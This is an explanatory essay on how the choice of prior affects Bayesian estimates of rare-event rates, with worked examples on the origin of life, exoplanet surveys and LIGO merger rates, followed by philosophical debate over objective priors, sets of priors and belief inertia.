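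Suppose one event happens at time t and the prior on its rate λ is log-uniform. Raising the prior to the power α gives λ^(−α), so the posterior is proportional to λ^(1−α)e^(−λt), a gamma distribution with shape 2 − α and mean (2 − α)/t. The mean is 1.2/t for α = 0.8 and 0.75/t for α = 1.25. At α = 2 the posterior is improper. If the analyst instead raises the likelihood to the power α, the posterior is proportional to λ^(α−1)e^(−αλt). Its mean stays at 1/t for every α and only its width changes.

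Kallioinen and colleagues measure the movement as the distance between the cumulative curves for each doubling of α, on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat 0.05 as the threshold for sensitivity, which for a normal posterior corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations. For the single event, the distance is about 0.33 for the prior and 0.16 for the likelihood.

Comparing the two numbers helps to find the cause. If the posterior is sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, the prior may conflict with the data. Strengthening the prior would then move the mean one way, and strengthening the likelihood would move it the other. If the posterior is more sensitive to the prior than to the likelihood, the data are weak. The single event is a case of weak data, since scaling the likelihood doesn't move the mean. Kallioinen and colleagues give a similar example of a researcher who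 expects a rate of about one in 1,000 and collects 100 observations, all negative.

In the life example, raising the prior to a power α slightly different from 1 can change the answer substantially. With bounds of 0.001 and 1,000 per Gyr, the posterior probability that λ is below 1 per Gyr is 4.8% for α = 0.9, 9.1% for α = 1 and 17% for α = 1.1. If the lower bound is 10⁻²², these probabilities are 8%, 38% and 96%.

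Power-scaling cannot detect the influence of a uniform prior, because the prior is a constant and a constant raised to any power is still a constant. An analyst who observes one event and uses a uniform prior on λ would therefore measure a prior sensitivity of zero, even though switching to the log-uniform prior halves the posterior mean. Kallioinen and colleagues state that power-scaling does not affect flat priors, and in their body fat example they replaced the software's flat priors before running the check.

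The check can miss the influence of other priors too, because whether a prior is flat depends on the scale. The next table shows the shape of the posterior after one event when an analyst writes the same prior on three scales, raises it to the power α, and converts back to λ.

| Scale on which the analyst writes the prior | Uniform prior on λ | Log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Rate, λ | 2 | 2 − α |
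| Logarithm of the rate, ln λ | 1 + α | 1 |
| Average waiting time, 1/λ | 2α | α |

At α = 1, each column gives the same posterior on every scale, as it must. Away from 1, the uniform and log-uniform priors each look perfectly robust on one scale and very sensitive on another. Strengthening the log-uniform prior raises the estimated rate if done on the waiting-time scale and lowers it if done on the rate scale. A sensitivity of zero may mean only that the analyst chose the scale on which the prior is flat.

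Geometric contamination, a different way of mixing priors, avoids this problem. *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang, 2019) studies this method, in which the prior is proportional to π₀^(1−ε)q^ε. If q is flat, this is power-scaling with α = 1 − ε. If π₀ is uniform and q is log-uniform, the prior becomes λ^(−ε) and the posterior after one event has shape 2 − ε, so the check detects the sensitivity that power-scaling missed. The result is also the same on every scale, because the conversion factors for π₀ and q combine into a single one. But the analyst has to choose a second prior, q, which power-scaling was meant to avoid.

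Power-scaling also never gives probability to values that the original prior excluded, so it can't show that a bound is in the wrong place. Because it is local, it can miss the effects of larger changes to the prior. In one of Kallioinen and colleagues' examples, about a bacterial infection, power-scaling found no sensitivity in the estimated treatment effects, but switching to a different prior for another part of the model changed them. Power-scaling did flag that other part.

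### Faster checks for larger models

Recomputing a posterior is easy with one unknown, but each refit of a model with many unknowns can take hours, so much recent work tries to avoid refitting. Kallioinen and colleagues take random draws from the original posterior and weight each by p(λ)^(α−1), so that the weighted draws represent the posterior under the scaled prior. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) applied their method to the timing of aggressive episodes among young psychiatric inpatients with autism. When the model estimated each person's rates separately, the estimates for people with few or no episodes were highly sensitive to scaling the prior, as one would expect for a single event.

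*Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison* (2026) reweights draws to test other priors when comparing models, and tracks the share of draws that remain useful. In one test, that share fell to about 0.65 when the new prior was nearly as narrow as the likelihood. It fell to almost zero when the prior was narrower, which made the weights unreliable. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) computes a curve of Bayes factors across prior settings from one additional fit. The Bayes factor also depends on the choice of likelihood, which this curve doesn't test. *bayprior* (2026) checks certain standard priors for conflict with the data before anyone fits a model.

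Reweighting can't add rates that the original prior excluded, which matters for rare events. Draws from a posterior with a lower bound of 10⁻³ per Gyr include no rates below it, so an analyst who wants to know what happens at 10⁻²² has to fit the model again with a wider prior.

### What a failed check licenses

A failed check doesn't show that the prior is wrong. Kallioinen and colleagues stress that sensitivity is not a problem in itself, and that analysts should not keep adjusting priors until the warnings stop. Doing so would select a prior for its agreement with the data and make the posterior look better supported than it is.

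Sometimes a check reveals a mistake that justifies a new prior. In the body fat example, the analysts gave every measurement's coefficient the same prior, intending it to be weak. But wrist size varies far less than abdomen size (their variances are 0.83 and 103), so the prior was much stronger for the wrist than they meant. Rescaling it changed the wrist coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86. Their reason for the change didn't depend on which answer they preferred. Kallioinen and colleagues add that if the original prior had expressed real knowledge, changing it might not have been appropriate.

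An analyst who has no reason to prefer one prior should report how much the answer varies between priors. For the early start of life, that means giving the Bayes factor, the probability that λ is below 1 per Gyr under each of the three priors, and how much the log-uniform probability changes with the lower bound on λ. Readers who have grounds for one of these priors can then use the corresponding answer.

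This spread depends on which priors the analyst tried, so it is not a credible interval. It has no stated probability of containing the true value, and another prior could widen it. An analyst may leave out a prior but has to say why, and the reason can't be the estimate that prior gives.

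## How much does a second observation change?

Observing a second event narrows the spread between the estimates from different priors. With two events, the gamma posterior has shape 2 + a, where a is the number of imaginary events that the prior contributes. In the table, the two waits total 2 units of time, an average of 1. The last column repeats the result for one event at t = 1.

| Prior | Shape | Mean of λ | 95% interval for λ | Probability that λ < 0.1 | Same probability after one event |
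|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3 | 1.5 | 0.31 to 3.61 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Jeffreys, for counts | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.21 to 3.21 | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Log-uniform | 2 | 1 | 0.12 to 2.79 | 1.8% | 9.5% |
| Inverse-uniform | 1 | 0.5 | 0.013 to 1.84 | 18% | undefined |

The lower limits under the uniform and log-uniform priors differ by a factor of almost ten after one event and by a factor of 2.6 after two. The inverse-uniform prior gives a proper posterior only after the second event.

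A second observation changes the result most at slow rates, because each timed event multiplies the likelihood by another factor of λ, which is small there. Under the log-uniform prior, the probability that λ is below 0.01 falls from 1% to 0.02%. The uniform prior still makes such rates about 150 times less probable than the log-uniform prior does, but this no longer matters much because both probabilities are close to zero.

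### A second origin of life

Spiegel and Turner applied this idea to Mars. Suppose researchers found that life had arisen there independently of life on Earth. They assumed that Mars could support abiogenesis from an age of 0.5 billion years and that life had begun by an age of 1 billion. The probability of that is 1 − e^(−0.5λ), and it multiplies the likelihood for Earth:

P(data | λ) = (1 − e^(−0.5λ)) × (1 − e^(−λΔt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λΔt₂)).

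Earth's part of this formula is flat at slow rates because of the selection effect. No such effect applies to Mars, because nothing required life to originate there too. The factor for Mars is close to 0.5λ when λ is small, so the whole likelihood now falls to zero as λ does, instead of staying flat.

The next table applies the formula to the optimistic figures, with priors cut off at 0.001 and 1,000 per Gyr as before.

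| Prior | Probability that λ > 1, Earth alone | Probability that λ > 1, Earth and Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.99% | 99.997% |
| Log-uniform | 91% | 99% |
| Inverse-uniform | 0.6% | 55% |

The log-uniform result also stops depending on the lower bound. With Mars included, the probability of a rate below 1 per Gyr is 1% and the 95% lower limit on λ is 3.2 per Gyr, whether the bound is 10⁻³ or 10⁻²².

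The inverse-uniform prior is harder to overcome. Its posterior is still improper without a lower bound, as it was after a single timed event, and extending that bound to 10⁻²² lowers the 55% to 16%. Someone who starts from that prior would need a third origin to get an answer that does not depend on the bound.

These results assume that the two origins were independent. If a meteorite carried microbes from one planet to the other, Martian life would not count as a second observation. They also assume the same λ for both planets, though Mars and Earth may have differed in ways that affected the chemistry.

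The formula also assumes that researchers chose the planet before looking for life. If they examined 1,000 planets and found life on one, the likelihood of p, the chance of life on a planet, would be 1,000p(1 − p)⁹⁹⁹, which peaks at one in a thousand. The discovery would still rule out extremely small values of p, but the 999 failures would rule out large ones. Reporting only the success would make life look much more common than the evidence implies.

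### How much other evidence would add

Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, asked which kinds of evidence would be most informative about λ. They thought that nobody could determine the posterior without knowing the right prior, so they measured how far new evidence would move it. Their measure, information gain, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of λ after and before the new evidence, which is zero if nothing changes. Bernardo used the same divergence for the reference prior. When they considered earlier dates for life, they started from the posterior for an origin within 1 billion years of Earth becoming habitable, since that much is already known.

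Suppose an analyst with a log-uniform prior has seen one event at t = 1. If the next wait is also 1, the information gain is 0.12 in natural-log units. If the next wait is 10, the gain is 1.0. A surprising observation gives more information than an expected one, even though each is a single event.

Chen and Kipping simulated three kinds of evidence, using a log-uniform prior with a lower bound of 10⁻³ per Gyr. The first was an earlier date for life on Earth. As that date moves closer to the time Earth became habitable, fast rates become more probable, but the effect levels off once the interval between the two is much shorter than the average wait at the prior's upper bound. With an upper bound of 10 per Gyr, fossils showing that life began within about 30 million years would be nearly as informative as fossils showing that it began within one million. With an upper bound of 1 per Gyr, a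 date earlier than the present conservative one would add almost no information. A real example of this kind of evidence is the dating of the last common ancestor to 4.2 billion years ago, which Kipping later used.

They also imagined a laboratory with many containers, each reproducing conditions on an Earth-like planet, in which life never appears. They treated this failure as a hard upper limit on λ, where they cut off the prior. In their simulations, this usually produced larger gains than an earlier date did because it shifted probability toward slower rates. Part of that advantage comes from the hard cut-off, whereas a real series of failures would make fast rates gradually less probable. Turning those failures into a limit for a planet would also require knowing how a few litres over a few years compare with an ocean over millions of years.

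The last simulation was a survey of N exoplanets, planets around other stars, each about 5 billion years old. If life were found on 30% of them, the posterior would peak near 0.07 per Gyr and narrow as N grew. Of the three simulations, only this one bounds the rate from both sides. An earlier date can only raise the lower limit, and the upper limit in the laboratory case is an assumption.

In Chen and Kipping's simulations, a survey that found life on every planet would add little information, because the prior and Earth's early start already predict that result. With the optimistic figures and bounds of 10⁻³ and 1,000 per Gyr, an analyst should expect life on about 95% of such planets. That figure falls to 79% with a lower bound of 10⁻¹¹ and to 65% with 10⁻²², which would make the same survey result more surprising. Information gain therefore also depends on the prior. Chen and Kipping acknowledge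 that the bounds affect which experiment looks most useful, and that a single number doesn't distinguish an experiment that yields a limit from one that yields a measurement.

### Counting the places where life could have begun

Evidence about the early Earth could also narrow the estimate without a second known origin of life. *A Bayesian Analysis of the Probability of the Origin of Life* (Lingam, Nichols and Balbi, 2024) relates the number of sites where life could have started to the chance of its starting at each one. The candidate sites range from underwater volcanoes to natural nuclear reactors, and the paper considers three scenarios, with 10, 10¹⁶ and 10³¹ sites. Under an agnostic prior, the estimated chance per site is almost inversely proportional to the number of sites.

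Lingam expected the opposite, reasoning that more sites, like more lottery tickets, give a better chance of success. But we already know that life started, and the question is how likely it was at each site. If p is the chance per site and N the number of sites, life starts somewhere on Earth with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, the formula that Balbi and Lingam had used for planets in the galaxy. With a log-uniform prior that extends to much smaller values of p, this likelihood gives 95% lower limits on p of 0.015, 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 2 × 10⁻³⁰ for the three scenarios.

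The number of sites, N, strongly affects the estimate of p but has much less effect on the estimate of Np, the expected number of origins on Earth. The lower limit on Np moves only from 0.15 to 20 while N changes by 30 orders of magnitude. Evidence that life needs a very rare kind of pool would raise the estimate of p for such pools but barely change the estimate of how often an Earth-like planet produces life.

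This calculation counts only Earth's sites, so it treats Earth as a planet chosen before life began there. If observers could have arisen on any of 10²² planets, N must include the sites on all of them, and the limits fall by about twenty orders of magnitude.

### What finding nothing would show

Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, worked out what astronomers could conclude about η, the fraction of planets with a given feature, such as life, if they surveyed dozens of planets and found it on none. If the prior density of η is proportional to η^(α−1)(1 − η)^(β−1), then N negative results add N to β. The team compared five priors and found that the conclusions depend relatively little on the choice after 20 to 50 clear negatives. About 40 would give a 99.9% probability that η is below 0.2, and about 80 would give the same probability that it is below 0.1.

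Planned telescopes fall near the lower end of that range. The Large Interferometer for Exoplanets, a proposed space mission, would study about 6 suitable planets in its basic design and 16 in a larger one. If it found nothing, the upper limits under the Jeffreys prior would be 57% and 28%. If the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a planned NASA telescope, found nothing in a sample of 20 planets, the limit would be 23%.

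The priors agree on upper limits but not on how rare life might be. The probability of 40 negatives is (1 − η)⁴⁰, which is practically 1 for every η far below 1/40. The likelihood is therefore flat there too, and the dispute about abiogenesis concerns values in that range. The table gives results for four of the five priors. The optimistic prior is the posterior of someone who starts with a uniform prior and counts Earth as a success and Mars and Venus as failures. The pessimistic prior has α = β = 0.005, which is close to Haldane's prior.

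| Prior on η | 99.9% upper limit after 40 negatives | Probability that η < 10⁻⁶, before | Probability that η < 10⁻⁶, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 19% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Uniform | 16% | 0.0001% | 0.004% |
| Jeffreys | 13% | 0.06% | 0.7% |
| Pessimistic | 2.6% | 47% | 95% |

All four analysts would agree that most planets have no life, but they would still disagree completely about whether it is present on one planet in a hundred or one in a billion. Under the pessimistic prior, the first negative result raises the probability that η is below one in a million from 47% to 93%, much as one dissolved sample is enough to convince Jaynes's chemist. The remaining 39 results raise it by two more percentage points.

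Mistakes in reading the observations limit the survey more than its size does. If 20% of the apparent negatives are really planets with undetected life, Angerhausen and colleagues add them to the count, so the estimate of η can't fall below 20%, however many planets the telescope observes. Doubts about whether a planet belongs in the sample do less damage. If half the targets are the wrong kind of planet, doubling the sample restores the result. A 5% chance of misreading each planet weakens the upper limit more than a 50% chance of having chosen the wrong kind.

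### Black holes: one event, then 267

Nobody can yet check an estimate of abiogenesis against a larger sample. Gravitational-wave astronomers can check theirs, because they estimated rates from single events and then kept observing. On 14 September 2015 the two detectors of LIGO, an American observatory, recorded gravitational waves for the first time. The signal, GW150914, came from two merging black holes.

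In *The Rate of Binary Black Hole Mergers Inferred from Advanced LIGO Observations*, Abbott and colleagues (2016) estimated how many such mergers happen per cubic gigaparsec per year. (A gigaparsec is about 3.3 billion light years.) The expected number of detections is R⟨VT⟩, where R is the merger rate and ⟨VT⟩ is the volume of space the detectors could search multiplied by the time they spent searching it, about 0.082 cubic gigaparsec-years for mergers like GW150914. R⟨VT⟩ takes the place of λt in the earlier formulas. With the Jeffreys prior for counts, the posterior is proportional to √R e^(−R⟨VT⟩), and the team reported a median of 14 with a 90% interval of 2 to 53.

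A companion paper, *Supplement* (2016), compares this prior with the uniform and log-uniform ones and concludes that the choice has little influence on its results. That is reasonable for the main analysis, which also included fainter signals of uncertain origin and put the expected number of real ones at about three to five. For GW150914 alone, the choice changes the posterior mean by up to a factor of two.

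The next table gives the one-event estimate recomputed under each prior, with ⟨VT⟩ fixed at 0.082. The published interval is slightly wider because it includes uncertainty in ⟨VT⟩.

| Prior | Median merger rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20 | 4.3 to 58 |
| Jeffreys, for counts | 14 | 2.1 to 48 |
| Log-uniform | 8.5 | 0.6 to 37 |

In *GWTC-5.0*, the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations (2026) have since analysed 267 mergers. They put the black-hole merger rate between 27.5 and 49.4 at redshift 0.2, from which signals take about 2.5 billion years to reach us. The interval published in 2016 contains that whole range, as does the interval from the uniform prior, but the upper limit from the log-uniform prior falls in the middle of it. All three medians were too low.

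The success was partly luck, because the two estimates cover different ranges of black hole mass. The 2016 estimate assumed that every pair of merging black holes had the same masses as GW150914, about 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun. The 2026 figure covers black holes from 2.5 to 200 times the Sun's mass. Lighter black holes produce weaker signals, so detectors can find them only within a smaller volume of space, and each detection implies more unseen mergers.

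The 16 days of data that contained the first signal also contained a fainter one, LVT151012. Its probability of being real was 84% or 91%, depending on the search method. If real, it came from lighter black holes, of about 23 and 13 solar masses. Abbott and colleagues treated each signal as its own class of merger and added the two rates. The estimated total rose from 17 for the first class alone to 83 for both, with an interval of 20 to 251. This fivefold increase was larger than any change from switching between the three priors, because the second signal added a class of merger that the first had not represented.

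They also tried two assumed mass distributions. One assigned equal probability to equal intervals of log mass and gave a median of 61. The other made heavier black holes progressively rarer and gave a median of 200, with an interval of 40 to 600. The later range lies mostly below that interval. Their combined range of 2 to 600 is wide mainly because they did not know what kinds of black holes merge.

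With 267 mergers, replacing the uniform prior with the log-uniform one changes the mean overall rate by less than half a percent. Counting error alone would give a 90% interval of about ±10%, but the published interval is roughly ±30%, so most of its width must come from other uncertainties. Prior choices can still matter in parts of the mass range where the collaborations have detected few mergers. In their plots, they mark the regions that the data may not constrain.

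### Neutron stars: an earlier silence as the prior

In August 2017 LIGO and the European detector Virgo recorded GW170817, the first signal from two merging neutron stars, the dense remnants of exploded stars. Abbott and colleagues (2017), in *GW170817*, estimated a rate of 1,540 mergers per cubic gigaparsec per year, with a 90% interval of 320 to 4,740. Their prior was the result of LIGO's first observing run, which detected no such mergers and so set an upper limit of 12,600.

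An earlier run without events adds to the total ⟨VT⟩ but not to the count, so it lowers the estimate. The published interval closely matches a gamma posterior with shape 2, which a uniform prior and one event would give. If the analysis used that prior, the earlier run supplied about a sixth of the total ⟨VT⟩ and lowered the median from about 1,850 to 1,540. With the same data, the Jeffreys prior for counts would have given a median of 1,090, and the log-uniform prior a median of 640 with an interval of 47 to 2,750.

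Neutron-star mergers have remained scarce. The most recent part of the record in *GWTC-5.0* added 104 black-hole mergers but none involving a neutron star. Each further period of searching without a detection lowers the estimate. If the detectors searched ten times the ⟨VT⟩ of 2017 without another event, the median under the uniform prior would fall from 1,540 to 154, below the lower end of that prior's original interval. The median under the log-uniform prior would fall from 640 to 64, still inside that prior's wider original interval.

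### Does a detection inflate the estimate?

People usually estimate the rate of a rare event just after seeing one, which can bias the estimate upwards. Suppose an analyst stops observing at the first event, at time t, and reports the posterior median of the rate. Under the log-uniform prior, the median is 0.69/t and exceeds the true rate in exactly half of all cases. It is too high in 69% of cases under the Jeffreys prior for counts, and in 81% under the uniform prior.

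A worse bias arises if analysts watch for a fixed period but publish only when something happens. Suppose the true expected count is 0.1. About 90% of analysts will then see no events and publish nothing. The rest will see at least one, and even one event gives a median of 1.18 under the Jeffreys prior, about 12 times the true count. Their 90% intervals start at 0.18 or higher, so every published interval misses the true value.

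An analyst can correct for this bias by dividing the likelihood by the probability of seeing at least one event, as Brewer did for life on Earth. If μ is the expected count, the likelihood of one event becomes μe^(−μ)/(1 − e^(−μ)), which is close to 1 for every small μ. The likelihood is then nearly flat at slow rates again, so the prior again influences the estimate.

The gravitational-wave teams avoided much of the problem by how they collected and reported data. GW150914 arrived two days after LIGO's first run officially began. The team left the detectors unchanged for a total of 39 days, which yielded 16 days of simultaneous data, and calculated the rate over the whole period. A rate based on the first two days alone would have been at least eight times higher, or more than 110. The later value is 27.5 to 49.4. For neutron stars, the collaborations had published a limit before they detected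 any, and they carried that limit into the estimate after the first detection. That detection can be treated as an ordinary observation because the record would have existed without it.

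## What should one believe with no grounds for choosing a prior?

Gravitational-wave astronomers could wait for more mergers, but people who ask how easily life starts still have one event and several priors that lead to incompatible answers. Some statisticians and philosophers try to derive a single prior from the symmetry of the problem or from background knowledge. Others keep many priors at once, stop using probability in such cases, or report only the part of the calculation that needs no prior.

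### One prior, chosen by symmetry

Objective Bayesians hold that people with the same information should start from the same prior. Jaynes took this view, and the statistician James Berger has defended a more pragmatic form of it. Their best argument is that a difference in belief needs a reason. If two descriptions of a problem differ only in their labels, someone who assigns them different probabilities has added information that the evidence did not contain. Jaynes derived the log-uniform prior by applying this argument to two observers whose clocks run at different speeds.

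The argument gives the prior's shape but not its bounds, because any bound is a claim about the time scale. For the origin of life, moving the lower bound alone raised the probability of a slow rate from 9% to 38%. Kipping's prior on the fraction of reruns in which life appears needs no bounds, but it nearly rules out very rare life in advance.

Norton's *Ignorance and Indifference* (2006) finds a different fault: symmetry requirements can be too strong. He begins with a case where symmetry works. Suppose someone knows only that a glass contains between half and twice as much water as wine. Let x be the ratio of water to wine. The ratio of wine to water, 1/x, has the same range, and swapping the two words leaves the problem unchanged, so the same density should describe both ratios. A density proportional to 1/x meets this requirement, but a uniform density does not. Norton thinks this symmetry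 is more secure than the one between Jaynes's observers. Someone who measures in minutes and someone who measures in seconds both know whose numbers are sixty times larger, so their situations are not quite the same.

Suppose someone knows only that x lies between 0 and 1. Replacing x with 1 − x or with 1 − √(2x − x²) gives an equally good description. Each replacement undoes itself when applied twice, as swapping water and wine does. If the density must stay the same under the first replacement, x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. If it must also stay the same under the second, x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.134. Both can be true only if x has no chance of lying between 0.134 and 0.5. Repeating the argument from other points rules out the rest of the range too, so no density meets both requirements. Jaynes acknowledged in 1973 that a problem that leaves too much unspecified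 can have too many symmetries for any solution to exist. Norton notes that this admission is missing from Jaynes's final book.

A symmetry requirement can be undesirable even when some prior satisfies it. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, considers a series of coin tosses. If rearranging the list of possible sequences must not change a person's beliefs, the tosses become independent, and a thousand heads in a row would not change the forecast for the next toss. A different set of symmetry requirements allows only one prior, which makes a person certain before the first toss that all the tosses will come out the same way. Haldane's prior does this too. Symmetry can therefore select a usable prior only for someone who already knows which symmetries to require, which is itself a kind of knowledge.

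### One prior, drawn from background knowledge

Subjective Bayesians treat a prior as a person's actual belief, which the analyst must elicit by careful questioning, and they doubt that anyone is completely ignorant. The best argument for this approach is that the same data can justify different conclusions for people with different background knowledge. A reading one standard error above a reference value justifies odds of five to one that the true value is higher for the careful user of a precise gauge, but not for a researcher running a small drug trial, so a rule that gives both people the same prior misleads one of them.

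For abiogenesis, an analyst would question chemists. Few of them could state a distribution for λ directly, but they might estimate how large the first self-copying molecule had to be, how often such molecules formed and how long they lasted. The analyst could then combine these estimates into a distribution for λ.

But experts may disagree by many orders of magnitude about the rate at which life begins. Suppose two chemists agree that life began when a chain of RNA that could copy itself formed by chance from four kinds of building block. One thinks it had to be one particular chain of 20 units, and the other thinks it had to be one particular chain of 40. There are about 10¹² possible chains of 20 units and about 10²⁴ of 40, so even if long chains formed as often as short ones, the second chemist's rate would be a trillion times lower. Life's early start can't settle their disagreement,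 because on the optimistic figures it shifts the odds between any two rates by at most a factor of 15.

The analyst could average the two chemists' distributions, but the weights would determine the result. If one chemist is sure that life starts easily and the other is sure that it doesn't, equal weights would give a probability close to 50% that it does.

Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, shows how an arbitrary choice of prior can produce what looks like knowledge. Suppose a physical parameter has an infinite list of possible values and nobody has any idea which is correct. The probabilities must add up to one, so they can't all be equal. A subjective Bayesian therefore picks some decreasing series, which happens to give 0.00095 to the 135th value and 0.00005 to the 136th. Evidence then eliminates every value except these two. By Bayes's theorem, the 135th value now has a probability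 of 95%, although none of the evidence favours it over the 136th. Theorems about data overwhelming the prior don't help here, because they apply only when the data distinguish between the possibilities.

### A set of priors

Even a person with some relevant knowledge may have no reason to choose one exact probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses the example of the chance that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If someone answers 0.75, it is hard to say why the answer should not be 0.75001.

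The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce therefore represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions. Joyce compares the set to a committee whose members start with different opinions and update on the same evidence by Bayes's theorem. The person believes only what all the members agree on. If every member gives a claim a probability above 1/2, the person thinks it more likely than not. If some members put the probability above 1/2 and others below, the person has no settled view about whether the claim is more likely than not.

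Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, uses urns of 100 marbles, each black or white, to illustrate the appeal of using a set of priors. If an urn holds 50 of each color, the probability of drawing black is 1/2. Many people would also say 1/2 if the ratio were unknown, but that answer treats a lack of information the same as knowledge of an even split. A set of priors can distinguish the two cases. For the known urn, every prior in the set gives black a probability of 1/2, and for the unknown urn, the probabilities range from 0 to 1.

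The priors with density proportional to λ^(a−1) make a convenient set for a rate, with a running from 0 (log-uniform) to 1 (uniform). If they are all cut off at 0.001 and 1,000, the probability before any data that λ is below 0.1 ranges from 0.01% under the uniform prior to 33% under the log-uniform prior. After one event at t = 1, the posterior for each a is very nearly a gamma distribution with shape 1 + a, and this probability ranges from 0.5% to 9.5%. Someone with no grounds for choosing among these priors can now say that λ is probably above 0.1, since the probability of that is at least 90% under all of them. They can't say whether the probability of a slower rate is above or below 5%, because that depends on the prior. After a second event, with the two waits totalling 2, the range narrows to between 0.1% and 1.8%.

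One learns quickly with this set, but ignorance gives no reason to leave out priors that favour slow rates, such as the inverse-uniform prior (a = −1), which is uniform over average waiting times. If we extend the set to lower values of a, without a lower cut-off on λ, the highest probability that λ is below 0.1 after the single event rises to 35% when the lowest a is −0.5, 83% when it is −0.9 and 98% when it is −0.99.

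### Belief inertia

Extending the set far enough stops it from learning at all. Suppose it contains every possible prior, and consider the claim that λ is below 0.1. Take one rate at which the claim is true and one at which it is false, and let L_A and L_B be their likelihoods. A prior that gives weight w to the first rate and 1 − w to the second has posterior odds of

[w / (1 − w)] × (L_A / L_B).

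As long as both likelihoods are above zero, we can get any posterior odds by choosing w. The set contains all these priors, so the posterior probability of the claim still ranges from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this lack of change belief inertia.

For example, one event at t = 1 is 37 times more probable at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.01, so a prior that favours the slow rate by 37 to 1 gives even posterior odds. After a hundred such events, the prior must favour the slow rate by 10¹⁵⁷ to 1 to give even odds, and the set contains that prior too. Enough data would make any one of these priors yield a posterior that favours the fast rate, but for any amount of data, the set contains a prior whose posterior still favours the slow rate.

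Statisticians who use sets of priors therefore aim for near-ignorance, leaving out the most stubborn priors but keeping the set wide. Vallinder shows why this is hard, using a coin of unknown bias and a proposal that Joyce describes but does not endorse. The proposal admits any prior that gives some probability to every interval of biases and whose forecast for the first toss lies between two limits, say 0.1 and 0.9. Vallinder proves that whatever tosses follow, the set's forecasts for the next toss still cover the whole range between the limits.

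The proof uses beta distributions, which in effect add α imaginary heads and β imaginary tails to the record. Suppose a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. A prior with 5,100 imaginary heads and 900 imaginary tails satisfies both conditions. Its forecast is 0.85 before the real tosses and 5,600/7,000, or 0.8, after them. With enough imaginary tosses, a prior can keep the forecast at any other value between the limits.

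Vallinder suggests that the set could learn if it included only beta distributions in which neither α nor β is more than m times the other, for some fixed m. But this condition limits only the first forecast, to between 1/(m+1) and m/(m+1), and by the theorem such a limit is not enough for the set to learn. The prior with 5,100 heads and 900 tails meets the condition for m = 6.

What works is to limit the total size of the imaginary record. Bradley, who argues that inertia is no threat to a large class of sets, gives a formula that shows why. If the imaginary record has s tosses in total, and γ is the forecast before any data, the forecast after n real tosses is

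[n/(n + s)] × (observed share of heads) + [s/(n + s)] × γ.

With s fixed at 2 and γ anywhere between 0 and 1, the set's forecasts cover the whole range between 0 and 1 before any tosses. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, they lie between 0.499 and 0.501.

A similar set of priors exists for a rate λ. Each is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ), where b acts as an imaginary period added to the observation time. If a and b can each be anything between 0 and 1, the prior mean a/b can be any positive number, but after n events in time t the posterior mean lies between n/(t+1) and (n+1)/t. That range is 0.5 to 2 after one event at t = 1, and 0.95 to 1.05 after twenty events in twenty units of time. The limit on b is an assumption about time, though, because a limit of one year is very different from a limit of a billion years.

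With this set of priors, one can learn something from a single timed event but almost nothing from the early start of life. Before any data, the priors' probabilities that λ is below 0.1 run from 0 to 1. The early start can divide a prior's odds on a slow rate by 15 at most. Priors whose odds start a million or a trillion times higher than 15 still make a slow rate nearly certain, so the range is still 0 to 1. In 2009 Piatti and colleagues showed that near-ignorance often fails in this way when researchers observe the quantity of interest only through imperfect measurements.

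### Can a set narrow without going beyond the evidence?

Joyce accepts inertia for the coin of unknown bias because he thinks someone who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't know how the observed frequency of heads should change their opinion.

Vallinder replies that the problem would spread to almost everything. If a set must include every prior that the evidence permits, it must include nearly all priors before there is any evidence. Rules such as "if you learn that the chance is x, believe to degree x" don't narrow the set, because they apply only after one learns the chance. Physical theories can't supply the chance either, since the set starts with the full range of probabilities for each theory. A person who follows this policy would end up with the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1 for every claim that the evidence does not logically settle.

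One can object that stubborn priors are as much a problem for someone who uses a single prior. Vallinder answers that such a person is allowed, but not required, to choose a stubborn prior, whereas Joyce's view requires the set to include them. Any one prior also contains a finite amount of imaginary data, so enough real data will eventually outweigh it. Inertia arises because the set as a whole has no upper limit on stubbornness. The philosopher Sarah Moss defends solving inertia with rules that apply to the whole set. A cap on s is a rule of this kind.

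Such rules restore learning, but the evidence doesn't determine where the cap should be. Vallinder concludes that supporters of imprecise probability should either accept that the choice of set is largely subjective or give the priors weights that change as evidence arrives. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the same dilemma: ways of escaping inertia seem to conflict with the principle that beliefs should reflect only the evidence. Xu (2025) adds in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity* that inertia could make a person's beliefs depend on whether they thought of a new possibility before or after getting the evidence.

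Limiting the set of priors to a between 0 and 1 is therefore also a choice. It is more cautious than choosing one prior, and it shows how much the conclusion depends on a within those limits, but the analyst still has to justify leaving out a = −0.9.

### Ignorance without probabilities

Norton concludes from the same difficulties that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. In *Cosmic Confusions*, he imagines other universes with the same laws as ours but different values of Planck's constant h, which sets the scale of quantum effects. We know nothing about those values.

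The evidence then gives equal support to h being between 0 and 1, between 1 and 2, and between 2 and 3. It is just as neutral about √h, so it gives equal support to √h being between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2, which correspond to h being between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 4. So the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 4 have the same support, though the first is part of the second. Probabilities could agree with this only if h had no chance of lying between 2 and 4. But the interval from 2 to 3 has as much support as any other, so every interval would then have a probability of zero.

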